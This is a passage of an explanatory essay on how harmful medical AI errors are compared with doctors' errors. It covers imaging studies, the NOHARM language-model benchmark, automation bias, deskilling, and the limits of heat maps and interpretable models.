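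The AI matched the radiologists' reports on critical misses only when the researchers raised its sensitivity to 95.4%, which meant it missed 4.6% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 12.8% for the reports. An AI set to miss 8% would therefore have missed fewer abnormal X-rays than the radiologists but more of the critical ones. If only critical misses count, the AI's break-even error rate on these real X-rays was 4.6%.

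It is also lower than the formula in the previous section would suggest. The AI's misses had to fall to about 57. The formula would have required only a fall to about 82, roughly half, because at equal sensitivity the AI made about twice as many critical misses as the reports. At the higher sensitivity, roughly a quarter of the remaining misses were critical, up from 17%. Lowering the threshold removed the AI's trivial misses faster than its critical ones, so its average miss became more serious. Anyone who assumes that severity measured at one threshold holds at another could set the bar too low.

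These figures leave out false alarms. At 98% sensitivity, the AI flagged 345 of the 730 X-rays without abnormal findings, and at 99.9% it flagged 551. At 95.4% it would flag somewhat fewer than at 98%, but probably still many. Newman-Toker and colleagues argue that accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses should not count as better diagnosis.

In the use Plesner and colleagues had in mind, though, false alarms do fairly little harm. The AI would write a report by itself only when it classified an X-ray as unremarkable, and a radiologist would read the rest, as happens now. A false alarm then takes up radiologist time that the AI could have saved. False alarms would do more harm if the AI worked alone and every flag sent the patient for a CT scan.

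One radiologist graded the misses, so the study can't show whether a second would have agreed. Random inconsistency in the grading is a smaller concern, because it would tend to blur a difference between the AI and the reports rather than create one. A consistent bias could matter more. If this radiologist was unusually strict about badly placed tubes, for example, and the AI happened to miss more of those, the gap would look larger than it would with other graders. The grades also measure how urgently a radiologist would have reacted, not what happened to the patients, some of whose doctors may have already known about the finding.

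The result also comes from one product, and the researchers used it for a purpose the manufacturer hadn't intended. It normally scores 85 kinds of finding separately. For the study, the vendor rescaled these scores and used the highest to measure how likely it was that anything was wrong. This method doesn't seem to give dangerous findings extra weight, so a tool designed to be more cautious about them might do better. The X-rays date from 2020, and newer software may make different mistakes.

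In *RSNA's AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays (2024)*, a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Plesner explains the gap by saying that radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's situation and the AI does not. That has little to do with opacity, because an interpretable model given only the image would lack the same information, and a black box also given the patient's notes might not. The study is good evidence that an AI's misses can be worse than a radiologist's, but it doesn't show that opacity makes them worse.

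Knowing the patient's situation could also have led the study to overstate the gap in critical misses between the AI and the radiologists. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. If the radiologists saw some of the 100 insignificant findings they were counted as missing, their real miss rate was lower than 12.8%. To match it, the researchers would have had to set the AI to a higher sensitivity, where it makes fewer critical misses. The gap between 27 and 14 would then shrink, though it is impossible to tell by how much.

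Only a few examples have been published, but they are all the kind of thing that people miss too. The AI and the radiologist both missed a barely visible broken rib in a 49-year-old woman. In a 30-year-old woman, the radiologist missed enlarged lymph nodes that the AI flagged. At 98% sensitivity, the AI missed a suspicious area on the lining of a 67-year-old woman's lung, which the radiologist had noticed and sent her for a CT scan to check.

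In an earlier Danish study, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, the AI flagged 616 of 617 critical X-rays (99.8%), while radiologists' reports caught 558 of 597 (93.5%). The AI's threshold for flagging was so low that it cleared only 28% of the normal X-rays. There is also no sign that the AI's misses were worse on average. One of its 10 misses was critical, compared with 39 of the reports' 299, although a single critical miss is far too few to establish a rate.

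### Hip fractures and hidden subgroups

The clearest real counterpart to Roger is a neural network that looks for hip fractures. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of it on 400 X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, half of which showed a fracture. The network missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. Its sensitivity of 95.5% and specificity of 99.5% were higher than those of any doctor in the test.

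An audit then examined the ten errors individually. One missed fracture was so badly displaced that the bone was visibly out of line, and the researchers describe missing it as an inhuman error. Calling this hip unbroken seems close to being radically wrong, though Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubted that an answer to a yes-or-no question could be. The researchers suspect that the displaced pieces happened to form a smooth curve like one the network uses to identify a healthy hip, but they admit that one error can't establish this.

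It isn't clear that this error would have been especially harmful. A patient with a badly displaced hip fracture is usually in great pain and can't stand, so an emergency doctor would have good reason to look at the X-ray again, whereas someone with a subtle fracture might go home. The network's scores also separated hips with moderately or severely displaced fractures from unbroken hips almost perfectly, so a slightly lower threshold might well have caught the fracture it missed.

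The audit also found six patients whose bones looked abnormal for other reasons, such as Paget's disease, which distorts bone structure. The network got three of these six wrong, compared with seven of the other 394. Although six patients are very few, a hospital could use this finding to tell its staff not to rely on the network for patients with Paget's disease. It couldn't give a similar warning about fractures that happen to look like a smooth curve.

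The scoring made the radiologists' errors look worse than they were. The radiologists could answer that there was definitely a fracture, that there probably was or wasn't one but the patient needed another scan, or that there was none. The study counted only "definitely" as finding the fracture. A radiologist who suspected a fracture and asked for another scan therefore scored the same as one who saw nothing, although the first radiologist's patient would probably have got the right diagnosis later that day.

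The study's overall measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture gets a higher score than one without. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. When the researchers counted "probably a fracture" as a detection, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

The network did much worse at another hospital. On 81 X-rays from Stanford, with the threshold unchanged, it missed a quarter of the fractures. Its AUC was still 0.980, so it still separated broken hips from unbroken ones well, but its scores had shifted and the old threshold was far too high. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 brought sensitivity back to 97.4%, with a specificity of 87.8%. If the hospital had relied on the Adelaide results, it would have been using a system that the researchers considered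 clinically unusable there.

An average can hide a group of patients for whom a system works badly, even within a single hospital's data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this hidden stratification in their 2019 paper. Their most worrying example was a network that detected collapsed lungs in a large public set of chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients who had a chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung, and only 0.77 for those who didn't. The network had apparently learned to recognise the treatment.

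About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, so the average mostly reflected performance on patients with drains. These patients least needed a diagnosis, because someone had already made it. A collapsed lung can be fatal if untreated but is usually not dangerous once treated, so an AI could do well on average and still make severe errors. However, the study didn't test doctors on the same two groups, and they may also find a collapsed lung harder to spot without a drain.

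Hidden subgroups don't always contain the sickest patients. In another set of X-rays, of arms and hands, a network did worst on degenerative joint disease, which is rarely urgent. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that serious disease is usually rarer than mild disease, so systems will tend to train on fewer examples of it and do worse on it. That sounds plausible, but it is a rule of thumb, and developers can collect more examples of a dangerous disease once they know the system is weak on it.

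It is often hard to find where an imaging system fails. *Beyond Metadata (2026)* explains that the groups in which these systems fail don't always match the information developers have about patients, such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis (2026)* explains that failures can also be tied to features of the image signal that no clinical record mentions. These features come close to meeting the first condition for a strange error, since a doctor looking at the image might not notice them or think they mattered.

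### Harmful advice from language models

The systems that did best in the 2026 diagnostic tests are language models, and none of the imaging studies covers them. NOHARM, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, provides the most detailed grading of how harmful their mistakes could be. It covers much more than diagnosis, because it grades advice about what to do next for a patient, including tests, drugs and follow-up.

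For each case, three physicians rated possible actions, 4,249 across the benchmark, by how much harm would come from doing the wrong ones or leaving out the right ones. A mistake counted as severe only if all three agreed. By this standard, the main models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest rates.

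More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. Unlike Roger's hippopotamus, a missing recommendation leaves nothing absurd on the page for a doctor to notice. Some omissions may be less serious than they sound. Wu and colleagues say that their grading software was strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer had implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might have arranged anyway.

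For one part of the benchmark, physicians chose changes to each case that shouldn't affect the recommendations, such as an extra detail in the patient's medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases. So language models react to things that doctors consider irrelevant, which is the first of Rathkopf and Heinrichs's two conditions for a strange error. The results don't show how often the reaction was radical.

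Leading AI models also outscored the general physicians in Wu and colleagues' randomised study, even when the physicians could consult an AI. Because more harmful mistakes lost more marks, the result favours the AI on potential harm as well as accuracy. But the score combines the number of mistakes with their severity, so the physicians may have scored lower because they made more mistakes, each no worse than the AI's or even milder. Strict grading of omissions may also have lowered their scores if they wrote shorter plans that didn't mention routine steps.

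Patients who consult a chatbot at home get its advice without a doctor checking it. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions (2025)* had physicians review four chatbots' answers to 222 questions about primary care. They judged 5% of the answers from Anthropic's Claude unsafe, and 13% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama. The models are now old. Doctors didn't answer the same questions, so these figures can't show whose errors are worse.

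Language models can grade severity faster than people can, but the scores can depend heavily on which model is used. *No-Harm-Jury (2026)* cites a study in which agreement between different models' scores was only 0.042, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Each model's scores were consistent with its own earlier ones, so anyone using a single model could easily mistake them for a valid measure of severity. Wu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having physicians decide in advance how harmful each action or omission would be. Their software only had to identify which of the actions an answer contained, and its results matched physicians' judgments about as closely as the physicians' judgments matched one another.

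## Who notices a wrong diagnosis

If a doctor tells a woman with a clot in her lung that she has pulled a muscle, the mistake may not harm her if somebody notices in time. In the invented case, people caught half of the doctor's errors but only a fifth of the AI's, and this difference affected the result slightly more than the greater severity of the AI's errors did. Whether real catch rates differ that much depends on who gets a chance to notice a mistake and what would make them suspicious.

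### How people discover a doctor's error

The doctor may begin to doubt the diagnosis herself, perhaps because pressing on the muscle doesn't make the woman's pain worse. She may then order a blood test for clots or tell the woman to come back if she becomes short of breath. A colleague reading the notes may ask why nobody ordered a scan, or the woman may get a second opinion. A test for something else may show a result that a pulled muscle can't explain. Otherwise, the woman will probably return when she gets worse. If she dies, an autopsy may reveal the clot, which can help only other patients, and most people who die never have an autopsy.

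It is hard to know what share of errors people catch, because nobody can count the undiscovered ones. If a hospital's doctors make 100 errors and people discover 60, its records will include only those 60.

The figures are better for breast screening, where health services can trace women whose cancer appears later. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI, including MASAI, a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram and found cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women. Another 1.76 per 1,000 were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. The radiologists therefore did not detect about 26% of these cancers. Some were probably too small to see at the time, so not all were errors. But the figure leaves out slow-growing cancers that both radiologists missed and that caused no symptoms before the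 next screening.

Routine chest X-rays don't usually get a systematic second reading. Plesner and colleagues checked Danish hospital reports and found that the reports had missed about 13% of the abnormal X-rays. Without that check, doctors might have noticed some of the missed findings only after new symptoms or another scan.

### Which checks weaken when an AI makes the error

An AI could make the same mistake about the clot. A doctor who diagnoses a pulled muscle may know that she is unsure, but an AI that reports only "no clot" gives no indication of uncertainty. A language model can write as fluently about a wrong diagnosis as about a right one. Some programs also report a confidence score, which helps only if it tends to be low when the program is wrong.

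An AI can also remove doubts that a doctor already had. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiologists in training who rated mammograms and then reassessed them with an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so they had not necessarily seen anything new in the image.

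A colleague's questions are also less useful when the diagnosis comes from an opaque system. If a doctor says she ruled out a clot because the pain gets worse when she presses on the muscle, the colleague can press there and find that it doesn't. An opaque system offers no reason that anyone could check this way. A chatbot will give a reason when asked, but it may not be the real reason for its diagnosis. Running a scan through the same program again will normally give the same result, so it doesn't provide a second opinion.

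The later checks should depend less on whether a doctor or an AI made the mistake, because an unexpected test result, a patient who comes back and an autopsy provide the same evidence in both cases. But somebody has to reconsider the diagnosis instead of looking for another explanation. When the lupus patient in Boston got worse, the medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. A doctor who trusts an AI's diagnosis has more reason to look for explanations like that. And if an AI clears an X-ray that no radiologist then reads, the patient's return may be anyone's first chance to notice the error.

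Noticing individual errors also isn't enough to show that a program is bad. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later test on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors presumably recognised many of the cases it missed, but they saw patients one at a time and couldn't tell how often it failed.

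None of this shows that doctors are unusually gullible about machines. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Some doctors may even find it easier to contradict a program than a senior colleague. But a program can advise on every patient, while most patients never get an expert's second opinion, so AI may have many more chances to mislead doctors.

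### Why accuracy makes people less watchful

Suppose a radiologist checks an AI's readings of 5,000 mammograms a year and 40 of the women have cancer, which is close to the rate in the part of the MASAI trial that used AI. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, it will miss 4 of the 40, or one in every 1,250 mammograms. She will come across a missed cancer about once every three months, assuming she notices it. If a careful check takes two minutes, she will spend almost 42 hours on checks for every cancer the AI misses. If the AI missed only 2 of the 40, she would spend about 83 hours.

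She may understandably check less carefully over time, which could make the more accurate AI more dangerous. If she catches three of the first AI's four misses, one woman goes home with an undetected cancer. If she trusts the second AI so much that she catches neither of its two misses, two women go home with undetected cancers.

AI may also change what doctors expect to see. When a screening service uses it to sort mammograms by how likely they are to show cancer, some radiologists get a list with far more cancer than usual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* suggests that this may shift their threshold for flagging a mammogram without their realising it. The threshold could shift the other way for mammograms the AI rates as low-risk, where radiologists rarely see cancer and may need stronger evidence to suspect it.

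Even a doctor who spots a problem may find it easier to go along with the AI. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives the example of a thyroid lump that a doctor thinks is a harmless cyst but an AI flags as highly suspicious. If the doctor overrides the AI, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the lump turns out to be cancer. If she accepts its answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. The paper concludes that people who are already short of time can't be relied on as the final check, although regulators often recommend that doctors review AI output.

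### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI, though no AI was involved. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

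| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If we treat the suggestion as the diagnosis and the radiologist as its checker, the last column shows the share of wrong diagnoses that were caught. Even very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

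The catch rate in a real clinic may differ from these figures. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the 40 cases, far more often than those of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez points out. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong that often, so they might catch an even smaller share of the errors made by one that is rarely wrong. But no patient's health was at stake in the experiment, and radiologists may be more careful at work. The experiment also didn't compare these ratings with ratings made without any suggestion, so part of the gap between the columns may be due to the help radiologists got from correct suggestions.

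Experience can help protect against an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The AI marked the suspicious spot, so an experienced reader could look there and recognise a normal blood vessel.

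When an AI misses something, it leaves no mark for a doctor to check. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% on their own but only 39% with its help. The share they missed slightly more than doubled, from 29% to 61%. An increase that large would cancel out the benefit of halving the number of cancers an AI misses. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

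Language models can mislead even doctors who have learned about the models' weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

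The doctors who received faulty advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the first-choice diagnoses of the doctors with faulty advice were right only about 62% of the time in the other three.

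The Pakistani trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy below its usual level. Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had received the training, so its results also don't show whether training helps.

Evidence from actual care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared doctors' notes for patients who had and hadn't used a chatbot. The researchers found no systematic differences, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments. The trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake by the chatbot.

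The MASAI trial is stronger evidence because it followed what happened to the women. Radiologists using AI found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that appeared before the next screening were no more common, at 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. Radiologists may still have overlooked some cancers because the AI had missed them, but it helped them find more cancers than it led them to miss. The experiments with planted errors could not show this overall effect because they measured only the harm from trusting an AI when it is wrong.

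### When the doctor and the AI disagree

A doctor who notices that her diagnosis differs from an AI's still has to decide which to believe. In *Percentages and reasons* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2024), Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler argue that if the AI is opaque, she may have no rational way to decide.

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor 85%, and their answers differ on whether a mole is a melanoma. The doctor has first-order evidence, such as the mole's pattern and the patient's history. All she has from the AI is its answer and track record, which are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that good evidence exists elsewhere. She could compare reasons with a colleague, but the AI doesn't give its reasons.

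Herrmann and colleagues think a doctor who disagrees with an AI's diagnosis would know what to do if the AI were always right, or if it were less accurate than she is. If she and the AI were equally accurate, she could re-examine her evidence and then keep her own diagnosis. The difficult case is an AI that is more accurate than the doctor but still makes mistakes, which is the kind hospitals are most likely to want.

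They don't think the doctor can simply follow whichever has the better record, herself or the AI. She knows whether she is tired, the image is unusual or the case looks like a textbook example, so she can tell when she is more likely than usual to be right. She can't tell this about the AI. Its strange errors can occur in cases that look easy to people, and she hasn't seen its training data, so she may not realise that a new camera has made her images too different from that data.

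In some experiments, people have predicted which photographs an AI would misclassify. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that doctors could do the same, because the people in those experiments already knew what the photographs showed.

The doctor can learn a good deal from her own record and the AI's, even though the AI's 95% record isn't the probability that it is right about this mole. In 1,000 cases, she would make 150 errors and the AI 50. If they never made the same mistake, they would disagree about 200 moles, and the AI would be right about 150 of them, or 75%. If they were both wrong about 25 moles, they would disagree about 150, and the AI would be right about 125, or 83%. On a yes-or-no question, an AI with this record must be right in at least three-quarters of its disagreements with the doctor.

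Without further information, then, it is rational for the doctor to follow the AI. She may have a good reason not to, for example if her diagnosis depends on something she felt during the examination that the AI had no access to. Herrmann and colleagues accept that such evidence can justify ignoring the AI's answer.

A hospital could also record every disagreement between a doctor and the AI, how sure the doctor was and who turned out to be right. If the AI was right in 75% of all disagreements but only 40% of those in which the doctor felt certain, doctors who felt certain should keep their own diagnosis. The hospital could work this out without knowing the AI's reasons, but it would need many cases with known outcomes, and very rare errors would hardly affect the figures. The record could also become misleading if the hospital changed its cameras.

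A second doctor's opinion could help too, because it changes the odds that the AI is right. This holds even if, as Herrmann and colleagues object, the second doctor can't compare reasons with the AI either. Suppose the AI is right in 75% of disagreements and the second doctor judges these moles correctly 85% of the time, independently of the other two. The doctors are then right about 65% of the time when they agree with each other, and the AI is right about 94% of the time when the second doctor agrees with it. These numbers are probably too optimistic, because moles that cause disagreement tend to be difficult and doctors with similar training may make similar mistakes.

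The third reader could also be another AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three cases. One group also saw information about ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. But other models may be better at spotting planted errors than mistakes they would be inclined to make themselves.

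When a doctor and an AI disagree, the doctor doesn't always need to decide which is right. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old whose doctor suspects a stomach problem and recommends an outpatient appointment, while an AI warns of a heart problem and recommends immediate admission. They argue that the patient's values and the risks of each option matter as well as accuracy. If missing a heart problem does 10 units of harm and an unnecessary admission does 1, admitting the patient does less harm on average whenever the chance of a heart problem is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The doctor could therefore have good reason to follow the AI's advice even while thinking its diagnosis was probably wrong.

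None of these rules helps when the doctor and the AI agree on the wrong diagnosis, and automation bias makes that more likely. One precaution is for doctors to reach their own diagnosis before they look at the AI's. Sánchez presents this as part of a conceptual framework for how doctors could use AI well, not as something that trials have shown to work.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Doctors need certain skills to catch an AI's mistakes, but they may stop practising those skills once they use the AI regularly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI was on some days and off on others. They compared examinations done without the AI in roughly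 the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones, which would make adenomas less common, but more of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Sánchez notes that seasonal changes, longer-term trends or other differences between the patients could still explain it.

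The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063, compared with 0.062), so the additional misses may have been mostly less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study might not have detected a fall of almost half in that rate.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) replied to the study in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors may be redirecting their skills instead of losing them. With an AI watching for growths, a doctor might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They think this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong, so they recommend regular practice without it and separate checks of how doctors perform with and without it.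 The catch rate, though, depends on how well doctors do when the AI is wrong.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors may wait for the AI's marks instead of searching for themselves. They cite research in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when they used AI. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors say their own study offers hypotheses, not definitive conclusions. They also point out that loss of skill could make AI look more useful than it is. A review of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If AI had already made doctors in the comparison groups 6 points worse, about three-quarters of that gain would only make up for the loss.

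Other studies have not found a loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors and found no significant decline in unaided detection after they had used AI. The seven inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using it, 39.5% with it and 36.3% without it afterwards, but the rise from 31.9% to 36.3% could easily be due to chance. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results of another colonoscopy study reassuring. However, examinations with the AI switched off show only indirectly how often doctors spot a growth that the AI misses while it is running.

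## Whether explanations help doctors catch AI errors

If doctors overlook an AI's mistakes because they can't see the reasons for its diagnoses, showing them those reasons should help. Even a small improvement might be enough, since catching seven more of the AI's errors made it safer than the doctor in the invented case. But explanations can only help in this way if they give the AI's actual reasons and doctors can tell when a reason is bad.

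### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

A hospital can give doctors reasons for a model's output by using an interpretable model, such as a points checklist, or by keeping a black box and adding a post hoc explanation, which a separate program works out afterwards.

Suppose a black box predicts that a patient in intensive care is at high risk of kidney failure. One common kind of explanation program makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs each through the black box and finds a simple equation that gives similar results. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) gives an example in which the explanation attributes 25% of such a prediction to the patient's age, 20% to high blood pressure and 15% to high creatinine, a waste product in the blood.

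Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), point out that an equation used to explain a black box imitates the black box's answers and isn't based on what happened to real patients. The imitation can't be perfect, or a hospital could simply use the equation instead of the black box. Even when the two agree, they may have reached the same answer in different ways. Babic and colleagues therefore think that post hoc explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the black box works. Changing a few pixels of a scan may also produce a very different explanation.

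This criticism doesn't apply to interpretable models, where the explanation is the calculation itself.

### What a heat map leaves out

For scans, the usual post hoc explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map. A program estimates how much each pixel affected the AI's output and colours the image accordingly, often with red for the areas that affected it most.

The network that was much better at detecting collapsed lungs in patients who already had a chest drain might flag an X-ray and produce a heat map that is red over the upper left side of the chest. A doctor who can see a collapsed lung there may conclude that the network has recognised it. But the drain runs through the same part of the chest, so the red patch may cover both, and the map can't show which one the network reacted to. Grote writes that heat maps "tell clinicians where to look but not what to see". They also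 don't show how the network combined that area with the rest of the image, or what would have changed its answer.

Heat maps can reveal cruder faults, where a network relies on something visible but irrelevant. Grote cites DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who examined networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many of these networks relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. If the red patch is over lettering in the corner, anyone can see that something is wrong. Heat maps are much less likely to expose an error whose cause people can't see, such as the tiny changes that made a network mistake a panda for a gibbon.

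Heat maps may be more useful to developers than to doctors. A developer who notices that a network is using the lettering can fix the problem for every future patient, rather than catching a single error as a doctor would.

Some heat maps may not depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues, whose work Grote describes, made maps for a trained network and for an untrained one with random settings. The two sets were often much the same, so the trained network's maps can't have shown what it had learned. Other researchers found similar problems with medical images.

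Heat maps are least useful when an AI misses something. If it wrongly reports an X-ray as normal, there is no finding to highlight, and a map of whatever made the image look normal may draw the doctor's eye away from the disease. Heat maps should therefore help more with false alarms than with missed diseases, which usually do more harm.

### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors.

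The researchers also trained a less accurate model that consisted of readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the project, reports that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died.

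The rule predicted outcomes accurately, but using it to decide who could go home would have been dangerous, because hospitals would have withheld the intensive care that was keeping asthma patients alive. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients among them had also received intensive care and its predictions for them would have been correct.

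The project's researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned the asthma rule too. Nobody had found the rule in the networks, but the inference is reasonable because the pattern was real, the networks were good at finding patterns, and even the logistic regression model had learned it.

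The researchers could have checked the networks without understanding how they worked, by running each patient's record through a network twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predicted risks. They also knew several ways to correct the fault, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous rules that nobody had thought to check for. For example, pregnant women might have received prompt treatment too, and a network might have learned to underestimate their risk from pneumonia.

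The case shows that an interpretable model can reveal a misleading pattern in the data that an accuracy test would miss, so people can be wary of opaque models trained on the same data. It doesn't show that opaque models learn more dangerous rules than interpretable ones, since the interpretable models learned this one. It also doesn't show that a doctor treating a patient would have caught the error, because the researchers noticed the rule during development and had time to discuss it with medical experts.

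The case also involves predicting death rather than diagnosing disease. The models learned the rule because treatment had changed the outcome they were trained to predict. An AI that only decides whether an X-ray shows pneumonia wouldn't have this exact problem, although the effects of earlier care also caused errors in the network that learned to recognise chest drains.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of interpretable model on 14,199 patients from the project. It uses 46 facts about each patient, such as age and heart rate, and ten pairs of these facts:

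log-odds of death = baseline + contribution of each fact + contribution of each pair

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. Zero means a 50% chance of death, and −2.2, roughly the baseline, means about 10%. Being 86 adds about 0.35, which raises an otherwise average patient's risk to about 14%, and being under 50 subtracts about 0.27, which lowers it to about 8%. Doctors can look at a graph of each factor's contribution, and if they see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, they can delete or redraw that graph. Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients, and suspected that these patients, too, had been treated earlier or more aggressively.

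This model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.846 and 0.849 of two less readable modern methods, so interpretability didn't reduce accuracy here. But when the same method was used to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had more than 4,000 contributions. Caruana and colleagues admit that experts can't carefully examine that many. A readable but dangerous rule that affected only a few patients could easily go unnoticed among them.

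### Whether a less accurate model can do less harm

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023) that patients may sometimes be better off with an interpretable system than with a more accurate black box. They are replying to philosophers and doctors who think tested accuracy matters more than understanding. An accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, and people often reject advice from an algorithm they find opaque, even after seeing it do well, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion.

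An interpretable model can lead to fewer wrong diagnoses than a more accurate black box if doctors follow it more often. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 10% of patients on their own, the black box misdiagnoses 5% and the interpretable model misdiagnoses 6%. If doctors distrust the black box and follow it for only 500 of 1,000 patients, they will misdiagnose 25 of those patients and 50 of the rest, or 75 in total. If they follow the interpretable model for 900 of the 1,000, they will misdiagnose 54 of those patients and 10 of the rest, or 64 in total.

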